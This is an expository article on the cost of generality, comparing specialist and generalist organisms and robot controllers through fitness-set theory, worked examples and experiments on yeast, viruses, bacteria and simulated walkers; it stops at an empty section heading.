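# The cost of being a generalist in evolved and learned controllers

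## What specialists, generalists and the cost of generality are

In biology, a specialist is an organism that thrives in a narrow range of conditions, and a generalist copes with many. The koala lives almost entirely on eucalyptus leaves, while the raccoon eats berries, insects and eggs across most of North and Central America. Engineers use the same two words for the programs that control robots and other machines. A specialist program might make one robot walk very well but let a slightly taller one fall, while a generalist keeps both upright but makes each walk more slowly. The cost of generality is how much worse the generalist performs than the specialist in the specialist's own conditions. Researchers have looked for this cost in microbes, fish and simulated robots. They have found it to be large in some cases, small or absent in others, and occasionally negative, meaning that the generalist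 did better.

### A controller and its performance curve

A controller, usually called a policy in machine learning, is a rule that turns what a system senses into what it does. *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations* (Triebold and Yaman, 2023) uses a simulated robot that has to walk on two legs towards a goal. Its controller is a small neural network, a set of simple arithmetic units joined by connections with adjustable strengths called weights. The network has 584 weights, which determine how it turns 24 sensor readings into four motor commands. Triebold and Yaman could change the length and width of the robot's legs without changing the controller.

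Plotting a robot's score against its leg length, with the controller held fixed, gives a performance curve. If the controller practised at only one middling length, the curve will typically rise towards that length, peak at or near it, and fall as the legs get longer, because steps timed for one leg length suit another badly. Animals have performance curves too. According to *The Potential for Physiological Performance Curves to Shape Environmental Effects* (Killen, Cortese and colleagues, 2021), the top speed of cold-blooded animals typically rises gradually with temperature, peaks, and declines with further warming.

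The curve's two most important features are its peak and its breadth, the range of conditions in which the score stays acceptable. Researchers choose what counts as acceptable. Seebacher, Ducret and colleagues (2015), in *Generalist–specialist trade-off during thermal acclimation*, measured mosquitofish swimming and defined breadth as the range of temperatures in which a fish reached at least 80% of its own maximum. Triebold and Yaman instead set a fixed threshold of 280 points for their walker. The two rules can give opposite results. For example, a controller that scores 100 points on every leg length has the greatest possible breadth by the fish rule and none by the walker rule.

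### Where specialists and generalists come from

Living controllers evolve through mutation, which is random change in the genes, and selection, in which better-suited variants tend to leave more descendants. Fitness measures a variant's reproductive success, usually as how fast it multiplies compared with its rivals. Evolutionary search imitates this process in software. A program generates a batch of candidate controllers, scores them, and uses the scores to produce the next batch. In reinforcement learning, a controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the controller's weights so that the actions that earned more reward become more likely.

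A specialist is an organism or controller that evolved or trained in one condition or a narrow range of conditions, called its home condition. A generalist evolved or trained across a wide range. These labels describe history and don't guarantee good performance across that range, so a controller trained on many bodies may still manage only a few of them. Some biologists apply the words to single mutations. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* (McEnany and Good, 2026) defines a generalist mutation as one that has the same effect on fitness in both of two alternating environments, and a specialist mutation as one that helps more in one than in the other.

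### Robustness, generalisation and adaptation while running

Robustness means maintaining performance when conditions vary or are disturbed. Generalisation means performing well in conditions that never came up during selection or training. Triebold and Yaman expect robust networks to generalise better, but they test robustness on leg shapes close to those used in training and generalisation on shapes well beyond them.

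In machine learning, much depends on the training distribution, meaning the conditions a learner met in training and how often it met each. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes between new conditions that come from the same distribution and those that come from a different one. If a walker trained on legs 20 to 40 centimetres long, a 33-centimetre leg may be new to it but is within the range it practised. The claim that it can also walk on 60-centimetre legs, which are outside that range, is much stronger.

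Unlike the controllers discussed so far, an adaptive controller changes while it runs. It might use the robot's recent motion to estimate what sort of environment it is in and act accordingly. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes this approach from learning one fixed policy that withstands variation. Test rules must reflect this difference. Zero-shot generalisation allows no practice in the new condition, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, whereas work on transfer and meta-learning typically gives the learner several attempts to adjust.

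Biologists call an organism's ability to adjust in this way plasticity. Seebacher and colleagues kept mosquitofish at 20 °C for three weeks and then at 28 °C for three weeks. After the warmer period, the fish swam fastest at a higher temperature than before, so the whole curve had moved. An experimenter who lets an animal or robot adjust to each condition before measuring it may therefore record a wide, flat curve that combines points from several narrow ones.

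### The fair comparison

To measure the cost of generality, put a specialist and a generalist in the specialist's home condition and subtract:

cost of generality = specialist's score at home − generalist's score in the same condition

If the specialist scores 300 points on its own leg length and the generalist scores 260 on the same leg length, the cost of generality is 40 points. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* (Samani and Bell, 2016) calls a comparison of different lineages in one environment "local versus foreign" and a comparison of one lineage across environments "home versus away". Home versus away shows how narrow a specialist is, but not the cost of generality, because a generalist may match even a very narrow specialist in the specialist's home environment.

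Some published costs are measured differently. Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, plotted the fitness gains of yeast lineages in two environments, drew a straight line between the two specialists, and counted any lineage on that line as having no cost. Where the line slopes downward, a lineage halfway along it gains less fitness than each specialist does in that specialist's home environment. The subtraction above gives that lineage a cost in both environments, so a "no-cost generalist" in the yeast literature can have a cost as defined here.

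The subtraction isolates breadth only if the two sides have equal training budgets, equal size and equal information.

Budget is the hardest of these to define. Spraggett (2025), in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, trained controllers in simulation to make fallen humanoid robots stand up. Each controller had 600,000 steps of practice, whether it was learning one robot or six, so the shared controller got only about a sixth of its practice on each robot. Equal totals suit an engineer with a fixed computing budget, but testing whether a single design can master every robot requires equal practice per robot, continued until neither the shared controller nor the single-robot controllers improve.

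The cost of generality also depends on the unit used to measure it. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) improved a general-purpose controller for simulated robot arms, either on 16 tasks at once or on each task separately. With equal amounts of collected data, one of their methods reached similar gains in the joint run with 2.9 times fewer gradient steps, the small weight adjustments that make up training. The single-task controllers kept a slight lead on their own tasks. Whether that lead is worth having depends on whether data or computation is scarcer.

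Size means the number of weights in a network or the size of an organism's genome. Giving the generalist a larger network can hide the cost of generality, because a large enough network has room for several specialists. Triebold and Yaman gave every walker a controller with 584 weights. But when one controller could not manage all 64 leg shapes, their algorithm moved the difficult shapes into a separate group and evolved a new controller for them. It ended with two or three controllers on average, which together have more weights than the specialist they are compared with.

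Training on a single task gives a specialist information that a generalist may lack. *Contextualize Me* (2022) reports an experiment on a standard control task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. One general agent trained on 64 pole lengths without receiving the length as an input, and a separate specialist trained on each length. The general agent's average reward was only a little lower than the specialists', but it completed around 40% fewer episodes, so the measured cost of generality depends on the score used. The specialists didn't need the length as an input because training had already fitted their weights to it. The 40% gap therefore combines the effect of training on many lengths with the effect of not receiving the length.

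The missing measurement can by itself slow training. In a similar pole task in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023), most of the controllers that received the pole length passed an average reward of 400 before 100,000 training steps. The controller without it needed more than 600,000, though it then did about as well. Designers can sometimes supply the missing information. Rehberg and Alexis (2026) built a drone controller for many camera layouts and gave it a map of the directions that no camera covers, as described in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*. In simulation, it flew about as well as controllers trained for a single layout.

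### Two comparisons that mislead

A generalist can be fitter than its ancestor and still less fit than a specialist, so the ancestor is a poor baseline for measuring the cost of generality, even though experimenters usually have it in the freezer. In *Adaptation to pH stress by Vibrio fischeri can affect its symbiosis*, bacteria evolved for 2,000 generations in acid, in alkali, or in an alternation of the two. All three groups ended up fitter than their ancestors in the stressful conditions they had evolved in, and all three differed from one another. Some of the gain over an ancestor may also be unrelated to the particular environment. Samani and Bell grew yeast lines on a single food each, and by the 42nd cycle the average yield over all foods was 6.6 times the ancestor's, which they attribute to what the environments had in common. An ancestor new to the laboratory often performs poorly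 in every environment there, so early mutations can help in all of them at once.

The opposite mistake is to compare a generalist with a specialist that has had far more practice. Triebold and Yaman evolved generalist walkers for 64 leg shapes in about 2.2 times as many generations as the specialists took, or roughly a twenty-eighth as many per shape. The generalists scored lower on the standard body, but Triebold and Yaman remark that the time spent on other bodies could have gone into that one. The result leaves open whether 584 weights can encode a gait that is excellent on all 64 shapes.

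Giving a specialist and a generalist equal practice may not show whether generality itself has a cost, because a narrow job is often quicker to learn. *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning* (2022) gives the example of a corridor that leads to five possible targets, where a signal indicates the right one. A specialist whose target never changes succeeds quickly without learning what the signal means. The generalist has to learn to read the signal, which takes many attempts. If training stops early, the specialist looks inherently better when it has only learned its task sooner.

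The measured cost of generality is sometimes negative. Spraggett's shared controller was 20 percentage points behind the specialist on one robot and 18 behind on another, but 61 ahead on a third, whose specialist never learned to stand up. The best possible specialist never does worse on its own robot than a generalist of the same size and with the same inputs, because it could use the same controller. A negative cost therefore means that the specialist's training went wrong, and that training on other robots let the shared controller avoid the same failure.

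### Forced, historical and informational costs

A forced cost arises when no single design can do both jobs best. For example, if a bicycle has only one gear and it is low enough for steep hills, the rider has to pedal very fast on the flat. Samani and Bell give the anatomical example of a limb built as a hinged lever, which delivers either a slow, powerful stroke or a fast, weak one depending on where the pivot sits. A genetic change can also force a cost by helping in one environment and harming in another, which geneticists call antagonistic pleiotropy.

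A historical cost comes from too little selection or training in each condition. Someone who splits ten hours of practice between the piano and the violin will play the piano worse than someone who gave it all ten, but could catch up with more practice. In evolution, Visher and Boots (2020) explain in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a lineage that meets only one of its environments in each generation is under weaker selection to fix useful mutations, or remove harmful ones, that matter in just one of them.

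An informational cost arises when the controller cannot detect which condition it is in. A traveller who doesn't know what the weather will be packs clothes that are tolerable in any conditions but not ideal for any of them. With a forecast, the same traveller can choose suitable clothes from the same wardrobe.

These costs differ in what removes them. More practice removes a historical cost and a better sensor removes an informational one, but neither removes a forced cost. Real cases mix them. The pole controller without a length reading caught up after six times the training, so its lack of information appeared as a need for more practice. No amount of practice would remove the cost for a controller that has to commit itself before any sensor could detect the condition.

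### Why is not everything a generalist?

Conditions vary almost everywhere, so an organism that can use more of them has more places to live and more to eat, and should displace its narrower rivals. Specialists persist, however, and the ecologist Richard Levins, whose 1960s work is the starting point for Visher and Boots, inferred that adapting to several environments must have a cost. Builders of learned controllers have a similar impression. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents trained on a wider range of experience often end up with suboptimal solutions in individual environments.

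The existence of specialists is weak evidence that generality has a cost. Visher and Boots report that when virologists compare a virus's fitness on different hosts, the correlation is sometimes negative, sometimes zero and sometimes positive. A few of the yeast lineages that Fasanello and colleagues raised in alternating conditions did better than the specialists in the specialists' own environment. Specialists can also survive without a cost of generality. If a mutation helps greatly in one environment and hardly at all elsewhere, and the organism can choose where it lives, specialists can persist even though generalists have no disadvantage in any environment. Generalists may also just adapt more slowly than specialists.

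## Theory: when a compromise beats specialists

Even when a generalist must perform worse than each specialist in that specialist's own environment, a compromise between two environments may be the better design overall, because it does fairly well in both while each specialist does very well in only one. Whether the compromise is better depends on how quickly performance drops as a design moves away from the ideal for an environment, and on how scores from different environments combine. The usual illustration is a graph that Richard Levins introduced in 1962. Levins (1968), in *Evolution in Changing Environments*, made it part of a wider theory of how individuals' short-term adjustments affect a population's response to long-term change.

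### The fitness set and its outer edge

Every possible design can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its fitness in environment A on the horizontal axis and its fitness in environment B on the vertical axis. Levins called the collection of points the fitness set. Most of the points don't matter, because some other design does better in both environments. Those that remain form the outer edge, which runs from the A specialist at the lower right to the B specialist at the upper left. This edge is the trade-off front, or Pareto front, and a design on it can gain in one environment only by losing in the other. If one design were best in both, the front would shrink to a single point at the top right, and a generalist would not have to give up fitness in either environment.

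If an organism spends half its time in each environment and the two scores add up, all designs with the same average lie on a straight line that slopes down from left to right. The best design is the last point of the set that this line touches as it moves away from the origin. If the front bulges outward, that point is in the middle and the best design is a generalist, but if the front curves inward, the point is at one of the ends and the best design is a specialist. If A takes up a share p of the time instead of half, the line's slope becomes −p/(1−p), so making an environment more common shifts the best design towards that environment's specialist.

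Papers still differ on whether to call the outward-bulging case convex or concave. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, calls it convex because the filled region is a convex set. Kisdi (2001), in *Long-term adaptive diversity in Levene-type models*, calls it concave because its edge is the graph of a concave function.

According to Levins, the shape depends on how different the environments are compared with the tolerance of a single individual. It bulges outward when the environments are similar and curves inward when they are very different.

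### A worked example

Let a design be a single number x, such as the stride length of a walking controller, measured from the value that is ideal in environment A. The ideal in environment B lies a distance d away. Performance falls off as a bell curve:

score in A = exp(−x²/2)  score in B = exp(−(x−d)²/2)

A design scores 1 at the ideal, 0.61 one unit away, 0.14 two units away, and 0.01 three units away. The A specialist is at x = 0, and the midpoint design is at x = d/2.

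| Distance between ideals (d) | Midpoint design, in both environments | Specialist away from home | Specialist's ordinary average | Specialist's geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

At d = 1 the midpoint design has a better ordinary average than a specialist, 0.88 against 0.80. At d = 3 it has a worse one, 0.32 against 0.51, because a design halfway between two distant ideals is bad at both jobs. The cost of generality is 0.12 at d = 1 and 0.68 at d = 3. Since the generalist wins at d = 1 despite this unavoidable cost, measuring a cost doesn't by itself show that specialising is the better strategy.

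The switch starts at d = 2 and is gradual. Kisdi shows that for two bell curves of equal width, the front bulges outward when d is below 2, and its middle part curves inward when d is above 2. The midpoint design still beats a full specialist until d reaches about 2.21, but between 2 and 2.21 the best design is a partial specialist. At d = 2.1, for example, a design about halfway between the midpoint and one of the ideals averages 0.580, compared with 0.576 for the midpoint and 0.555 for a full specialist.

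### Scores that add and scores that multiply

The ordinary average is the right measure only if a good score in one environment can make up for a bad one in the other. If the whole population instead meets A one year and B the next, its numbers multiply from year to year, so the relevant measure is the geometric mean. For two equally common environments, this is the square root of the product of the two scores. At d = 3 the specialist scores 1 in one environment and 0.011 in the other, which gives a geometric mean of 0.11. The generalist at the midpoint scores 0.32 in both, so its geometric mean is also 0.32. After two years the generalist's lineage is about nine times as large as the specialist's, and after ten years about 77,000 times as large.

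With these bell curves, the midpoint design is the best single design under this rule however far apart the ideals are. Its geometric mean is exp(−d²/8). The specialist's is exp(−d²/4), which is the square of the midpoint's and therefore smaller, since both are below 1. The lines of equal success on Levins's graph now bend towards the origin instead of running straight, so they can touch an inward-curving front in its middle.

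Levins called the scale on which an organism meets its environment "grain". In a fine-grained environment, an individual passes through many patches of both kinds in its lifetime, and its fitness is an average over them. In a coarse-grained one, it spends the relevant part of its life in one kind of patch, and which kind is uncertain. Levins applied the arithmetic mean to the fine-grained case and the geometric mean to the coarse-grained one, and admitted that the 1962 paper had used the arithmetic mean for all variation in space. The theory's main predictions follow from this distinction. When environments differ by more than an individual can tolerate, fine-grained variation in space favours specialising on the more common habitat, while variation in time favours a population with several types.

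The same distinction applies to learned controllers. Reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward over the training distribution, so on an inward-curving front a fixed controller would tend to specialise in whichever condition occurs most often. An engineer who must avoid failure in every condition would need a different objective.

### Mixtures of specialists

Unlike a single organism, a population can include both kinds of specialist. At d = 3, a population of half A specialists and half B specialists has an average score of 0.51 every year, whichever environment arrives. That is higher than the generalist's 0.32, even when the years alternate. At d = 1, the same mixture scores 0.80, below the generalist's 0.88.

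On the graph, a mixture of two designs lies on the straight line between their points. Adding all such lines to the fitness set gives what Levins called the extended fitness set. This fills in any inward curve, so mixtures help only where the original front curves inward. Mixtures also need parents of each type to keep producing offspring of both types. If each specialist produced only its own type, each lineage's geometric mean fitness would still be 0.11.

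Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2018), in *Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments*, worked out when each strategy is best. In their model, organisms reproduce in discrete generations, the environment changes at random between two states, and offspring may switch to another type. The best strategy maximises long-run growth, which is the average of the logarithm of the population's fitness. Plotting the logarithms of fitness makes the lines of equal growth straight again, so Levins's sliding-line method still works.

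In one of their cases, an A specialist scores 1 in environment A and 0.2 in environment B, a B specialist scores 0.3 and 1, and a generalist scores 0.8 and 0.7. If A occurs in fewer than about 15% of generations, B specialists alone do best. Between about 15% and 41%, the best population is a mixture of B specialists and generalists, and between about 41% and 74% it is generalists alone. Between about 74% and 93% it is a mixture of generalists and A specialists, and above that A specialists alone do best. With two environments that change at random, the best mixture never needs more than two types.

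When there is no generalist and specialists die out almost completely in the wrong environment, the best mixture matches the proportion of each specialist to the probability of its environment. If environment B occurs 30% of the time, 30% of the offspring should be B specialists. Gamblers who want their money to grow as fast as possible over many bets follow the same rule.

These results change when the environment stays the same for many generations. The few specialists that suit a new state then have time to multiply and take over, so the population tracks the environment through selection. Mayer and colleagues found that in this regime the best strategy is to switch between specialists as often as the environment switches, and the generalist nearly disappears from the mixture. The change begins when conditions last about one generation.

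Specialists can also persist side by side without switching. In the case that Kisdi analyses, two habitats each support a fixed number of survivors, and the offspring then scatter over both. A rare type competes only with the residents of each habitat, so it can do well by taking many places in one and almost none in the other. In the worked example at d = 3, a rare A specialist in a population of midpoint generalists leaves about 1.56 times as many descendants as they do. At d = 1 it leaves 0.91 times as many and dies out. The general condition for a split is

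d² > 1 / (c(1−c))

where c is the share of survivors that comes from the first habitat. For two equal habitats this gives d > 2, the point at which the front starts to curve inward. If one habitat supplies only a tenth of the survivors, the ideals must be more than 3.3 apart.

Small mutations first bring the whole population to the compromise, and it splits into two diverging types only after it gets there. Brown and Pavlovic (1992), in *Evolution in heterogeneous environments*, describe such a population as having evolved to the bottom of a fitness valley. In their models, organisms migrate between habitats. As migration falls and the landscape becomes coarser, the stable outcome changes from one generalist species to several species, each increasingly specialised on its own habitat. Levins's original graph leaves out how fitness depends on the rest of the population, and Rueffler, Van Dooren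 and Metz (2004), in *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes*, extended the method to include this dependence.

### A bacterium that steers

Frankel, Pontius and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis*, applied this theory to a real controller. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. One network of proteins processes every chemical signal and controls when the cell tumbles. Frankel and colleagues fitted a model of that network to laboratory measurements, then simulated cells with different settings. They varied how often a cell tumbles and how long it takes to adapt to a change in signal. Each cell had to gather food from a dissolving parcel or reach a site it could colonise. For each combination of settings and conditions, they averaged 6,000 to 30,000 simulated paths.

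If the food appeared close by, the best cells tumbled almost constantly and adjusted quickly, which kept them in place. If it appeared far away, the best cells made longer runs and adjusted slowly, which let them pick up faint signals. The front bulged outward when the near and far sources were at similar distances, but came to curve inward as the difference between those distances grew, as in the worked example.

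They also found that the shape of the front can depend on how performance turns into survival. They took a pair of conditions in which the front was roughly neutral and converted food into a chance of survival with an S-shaped curve. The front bulged outward when a cell needed little food and survival rose gently with more, and curved inward when a cell needed a lot and survival rose steeply.

In the worked example, suppose that d = 1 and that survival requires a score of at least 0.8. The midpoint design scores 0.88 in both environments, so it survives in both. If the threshold is 0.9, the midpoint design survives in neither environment and no other single design survives in both, so only specialists live. Anyone who measures a trade-off in speed or reward therefore needs to know how those scores translate into the outcome that matters, such as offspring or completed jobs.

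The natural surroundings of these bacteria are poorly known, so the simulations can't tell which kind of front they face in the wild.

### Tolerance curves and the fixed area

In the worked example, every design's curve has the same height and width, and only the position of its peak can change. This excludes the most obvious kind of generalist, one with a wider curve. Models of tolerance curves let the width evolve too.

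In *Environmental Tolerance*, Lynch and Gabriel (1987) model a type's fitness along a gradient, such as temperature, as a bell curve with an area of 1. If V is the curve's variance, its breadth is √V and its peak height is 1/√(2πV), so doubling the breadth halves the peak. They then ask which breadth gives the highest fitness when conditions vary.

Let S be the variance in conditions between the places where different individuals live, and T the variance over time within one individual's life. Lynch and Gabriel assume that fitness multiplies over time, as daily chances of survival do. Leaving out constants and assuming that the peak is in the right place, the logarithm of fitness is

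−½ ln(V + S) − T/(2V)

The first term falls as the curve widens, because its peak gets lower, and the second rises because a wider curve performs better on bad days. The sum is greatest when V² = T(V + S). If conditions never change over time, so that T = 0, the best breadth is the narrowest possible, however much places differ. If all places are alike, so that S = 0, then V = T, and the best breadth equals the standard deviation of the fluctuations. Variation between places increases the best breadth only when conditions also vary over time. With S = T, the best V is about 1.6 times T.

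The best breadth also depends on how fitness accumulates. Gilchrist's 1995 model of how temperature sensitivity evolves adds up performance over a lifetime, which suits a trait like food intake, where a good day makes up for a bad one. Variation within a lifetime then no longer favours breadth, and generalists are favoured only when generations differ a lot. With Lynch and Gabriel's bell curves, the additive rule puts the best V at the variance between generations minus the variance within them, or at the narrowest possible curve if that difference is negative. The accumulation rule also explains a disagreement about fine-grained environments. Levins averaged fitness over the patches that an individual visits, which favours specialists when the patches differ a lot, whereas Lynch and Gabriel multiplied it, which favours generalists. Both can be right, since averaging suits feeding and multiplying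 suits survival.

Cold-blooded animals at higher latitudes perform over a wider range of temperatures. The standard explanation, for which Amarasekare and Johnson (2017) cite Gilchrist's model, is that the seasons differ more there.

None of these models can show that breadth must reduce peak performance, because they assume it by fixing the area under the performance curve. Lynch and Gabriel explicitly "assume" that a "jack-of-all-trades is a master of none". Levins had also fixed the area under the curve in his second model. In that model, when conditions vary over time, the best strategy gives each environment a share of the area equal to how often it occurs. Levins treated the agreement between this model and the fitness-set model as a sign that the conclusion was robust. But both models assume that generality involves a tradeoff, one by fixing the curve's area and the other by fixing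 its height and width, so their agreement is no evidence that the tradeoff exists.

Lynch and Gabriel concede that mutations must sometimes enlarge the area. If a mutant's curve is 1.5 times as broad as its parent's and has 1.6 times the area, its peak is about 7% higher and it does better at every point on the gradient, so its cost of generality is negative. They add that if such mutations are much more common than those that shift or reshape the curve, populations may often look poorly adapted. Whether two curves have equal areas also depends on the scale. Curves with the same area on a plain scale generally have different areas on a logarithmic one, and Lynch and Gabriel allow the scale to be transformed to make the curves bell-shaped. The models are best read as conditional predictions of how much breadth is worth having if breadth lowers the peak at a given rate. Whether it does so has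 to be measured, and a generalist may lag in an experiment for reasons that no fixed area captures, such as weaker selection in each environment.

### Feast, famine and a second trade-off

A front that curves inward doesn't always favour specialists. *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles* (Niimi, Furusawa and Himeoka, 2026) models microbes that receive food in pulses, each containing one of two nutrients. They eat each pulse quickly and then starve until the next one.

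Niimi and colleagues modeled two trade-offs. In the first, a type's growth rates on the two nutrients must multiply to a constant, so the trade-off front curves inward. If the generalist grows at rate m on both nutrients, one specialist grows at 2m on the first and m/2 on the second, and the other specialist does the reverse. Each specialist's average rate is 1.25m, higher than the generalist's m. In the second trade-off, types that grow faster also die faster when starved, at a rate of 0.01 × exp(growth rate). The exponential form comes from experiments in which *E. coli* that had grown faster died faster once their food was gone.

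The type with the highest ratio of average growth to average death takes over. When a population of one type is stable, its growth during the feast balances its deaths during the famine. A newcomer with a higher ratio gains more than it loses over the same cycle, so it spreads. As it spreads, the food runs out sooner and the residents start to decline.

At m = 0.4 the ratio is about 29 for the specialists and 27 for the generalist, and the specialists dominated in the simulations. At m = 0.8 it is about 31 for the specialists and 36 for the generalist, and the generalist dominated. The front has the same shape in both cases, but at high growth rates the specialist's fast growth on its favourite nutrient raises its death rate so steeply that the extra growth no longer makes up for it. When Niimi and colleagues allowed 51 types instead of three, the switch became gradual, and the population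 divided into two increasingly specialised groups as m fell below about 0.6.

The specialists succeed only if both are present. With only one in the simulation, the generalist won at every growth rate because no specialist limited its growth when the other nutrient arrived. Long gaps between pulses also helped specialists. At m = 0.8, their average numbers rose as the mean gap grew from about 100 to 300 time units, and exceeded the generalist's beyond about 400. A long gap reduces every type to small numbers, and the fastest grower then eats most of the next pulse. Niimi and colleagues regard the specialists' gains as short bursts that raise their average, since the generalist still has the higher ratio of growth to death. With three nutrients, the types that replaced the generalist at low growth rates were good at two nutrients and poor at the third. Niimi and colleagues found no conditions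 in which three single-nutrient specialists could stably coexist.

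## Theory: why generalists can lag without a forced trade-off

The models so far assume a trade-off. If a single design were instead the best possible one in every environment, Levins's trade-off front would shrink to a point. Generalists could still lag behind specialists because of their evolutionary history, since a population has to reach that design one mutation at a time and then keep it.

### Diluted selection

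Suppose a new allele, or version of a gene, raises an organism's reproductive success by a fraction s in one habitat and has no effect anywhere else. Its advantage is s for a specialist that never leaves this habitat, but averages only ps for a generalist that is there a fraction p of the time.

Most new alleles, including useful ones, vanish within a few generations because their first carriers happen to leave no offspring. An allele with a small advantage has a chance of about twice that advantage of spreading to the whole population. If an allele gives a 1% advantage in one habitat, its chance is about 2% in a specialist on that habitat, 1% in a generalist that spends half its time there, and 0.2% in one that spends a tenth of its time there. Whitlock (1996) and Kawecki (1994), whose work Visher and Boots review, argued that generalists can fall behind in this way even if they could in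 principle be as fit as a specialist in every habitat.

Dilution also weakens selection against harmful alleles. Suppose that each newborn has a 1% chance of carrying a new mutation that does harm in only one habitat. If the organism is seldom in that habitat, selection removes these mutations slowly, so they build up until they are removed as fast as they arise. In a large population, average fitness in that habitat then settles below its maximum by roughly the mutation rate divided by p, the fraction of time spent there. The shortfall is 1% for a specialist, 2% for a generalist that spends half its time there, and about 10% for one that spends a tenth. It doesn't depend on how harmful each mutation is, because milder mutations become more common before selection removes them.

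In a habitat that contributes very little to reproduction, there may be no balance between mutation and selection. Kawecki, Barton and Fry (1997), in *Mutational collapse of fitness in marginal habitats*, found a threshold contribution below which selection is too weak to stop harmful mutations from accumulating. Fitness in the habitat falls, so even fewer offspring come from it, which weakens selection there further. The population ends up specialised on its main habitat. The process doesn't need alleles that help in one habitat and harm in the other, though they make the collapse easier. Kawecki and Abrams (1999), in *Character displacement mediated by the accumulation of mutations affecting resource consumption abilities*, applied the same idea to two competing species that share two resources.

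Whitlock's caveat is that a generalist using two habitats may have twice as many individuals as a specialist, and therefore twice as many new mutations. If population size grows in proportion to the number of habitats used, the extra mutations exactly make up for each one's lower chance of spreading.

Useful alleles still spread more slowly in generalists. An allele with advantage s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to take over a population of N individuals. That is about 1,800 generations for an advantage of 1% among 10,000 specialists, and about 4,000 for an advantage diluted to 0.5% among 20,000 generalists. The delay matters little if the habitat stays the same, but a parasite has to keep up with hosts that keep evolving new defences, and a generalist parasite would always be further behind. Slow spread also gives harmful alleles more time to spread along with a useful one, and gives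 rival useful alleles more time to interfere with it.

### How a lag can become permanent

Draghi (2021) points out in *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* that the mutational collapse happens only if a habitat is very rare or unproductive. Draghi's simulations show that a population can specialise under milder conditions if organisms can also evolve to avoid a habitat.

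In the main case, organisms encounter environment A 75% of the time and environment B 25% of the time. Each organism has 100 genetic sites that affect fitness only in A and another 100 that affect fitness only in B. At every site, one allele raises fitness by 1%, so an organism with the beneficial allele at all 200 sites would have the maximum fitness in both environments. The populations of 10,000 start at about half the maximum fitness in each environment.

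About 0.17 useful mutations for A arise in the whole population per generation. Each has a diluted advantage of 0.75%, which gives it about a 1.5% chance of spreading, so one succeeds roughly every 400 generations. The same calculation for B, with a diluted advantage of 0.25%, gives one success roughly every 1,200 generations. Since a successful mutation for A needs about 2,500 generations to take over, several are usually spreading at once. If organisms don't exchange genes, useful mutations in different lineages can't combine, so they compete, which geneticists call clonal interference. Mutations for A tend to win because their diluted advantage is three times as large, and this slows adaptation to B much more than dilution alone would. In the simulations, free exchange of genes (recombination) removed most of this extra delay, but A still improved faster.

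Draghi then let the organisms evolve a tendency to refuse B and keep looking for A, at a 25% risk of dying in each search. Refusing B is beneficial only when an organism is at least 1.44 times as fit in A as in B. Fully adapted organisms never benefit from it, since a specialist population would lose about 8% of its members to searching and gain nothing. Yet all 400 populations without recombination became specialists, and so did 204 of 400 with free recombination. They crossed the 1.44 threshold while they were still adapting, because their fitness in A had improved first.

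After that, the populations stayed specialists. When organisms refuse B, there is almost no selection on their B sites, and harmful mutations there outnumber useful ones by twenty to one once half the sites have the right allele. Fitness in B could fall below its starting level. Draghi followed 28,000 populations for 400,000 generations across a range of settings, and none of those that had become specialist or generalist by the halfway point changed afterwards. Crowding in A made specialisation less common but did not eliminate it.

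Removing the trade-off doesn't always have this effect. In the simulations of *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes*, generalists evolved and diversity fell when there were no trade-offs. Some of Draghi's populations also stayed general, and about 82% of those never crossed the threshold. Whether a population specialises therefore depends on how unevenly it adapts early on, which in Draghi's model depends on how rare the second environment is and how freely genes recombine.

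### Specialists without a cost, and no-cost generalists

According to Visher and Boots, Fry (1996) argued that habitat choice can maintain specialists without a cost of generality. For example, an allele might raise fitness by 10% in habitat A and 1% in habitat B. An organism with this allele gains 5.5% on average if it uses both habitats equally, but 10% if it always chooses A. If finding A does not reduce fitness, a preference for A will spread. A generalist with the same allele is still as fit in A as the specialist, so the cost of generality is zero.

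Biologists use the term "no-cost generalist" for a type that has gained the ability to use a new environment without losing fitness in its original one. Such types exist in phi6, a virus that infects bacteria. Mutations that let phi6 infect a new host usually make it grow worse on its original host, but Bono, Draghi and Turner report in *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion* (2020) that a few are nearly harmless there and some are even beneficial. A generalist may also start with a mutation that lowers its fitness in the original environment and recover through later mutations.

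Remold (2012) proposed that interactions between genes could explain why no-cost generalists don't take over. The effect of one mutation often depends on which others are present, and this dependence can differ between environments. A mutation that doesn't reduce fitness now may therefore change which later mutations are useful, and on which hosts. Visher and Boots summarise this as a limit on the future adaptation of viruses, which a measurement of present fitness would miss.

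Bono and colleagues develop this into the general hypothesis that generalists lag because breadth reduces evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation. Dilution is one reason. Another is that a specialist can use any mutation that helps in its one environment, while a generalist can use only those that don't do too much harm in its other environments. Individual mutations can therefore have trade-offs even if the best design has none. The generalist can reach the same peak, but by fewer paths, some of which need extra mutations to repair earlier damage.

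Their most direct evidence comes from phi6. Specialist viruses could move to a new host through at least nine different mutations in several genes, while generalists that had already broadened their range could do so through only one or two, in a single gene. Both kinds did adapt, however, and the number of available mutations does not measure the speed of adaptation. Bono and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had tested the hypothesis directly.

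### When generalist designs are rare

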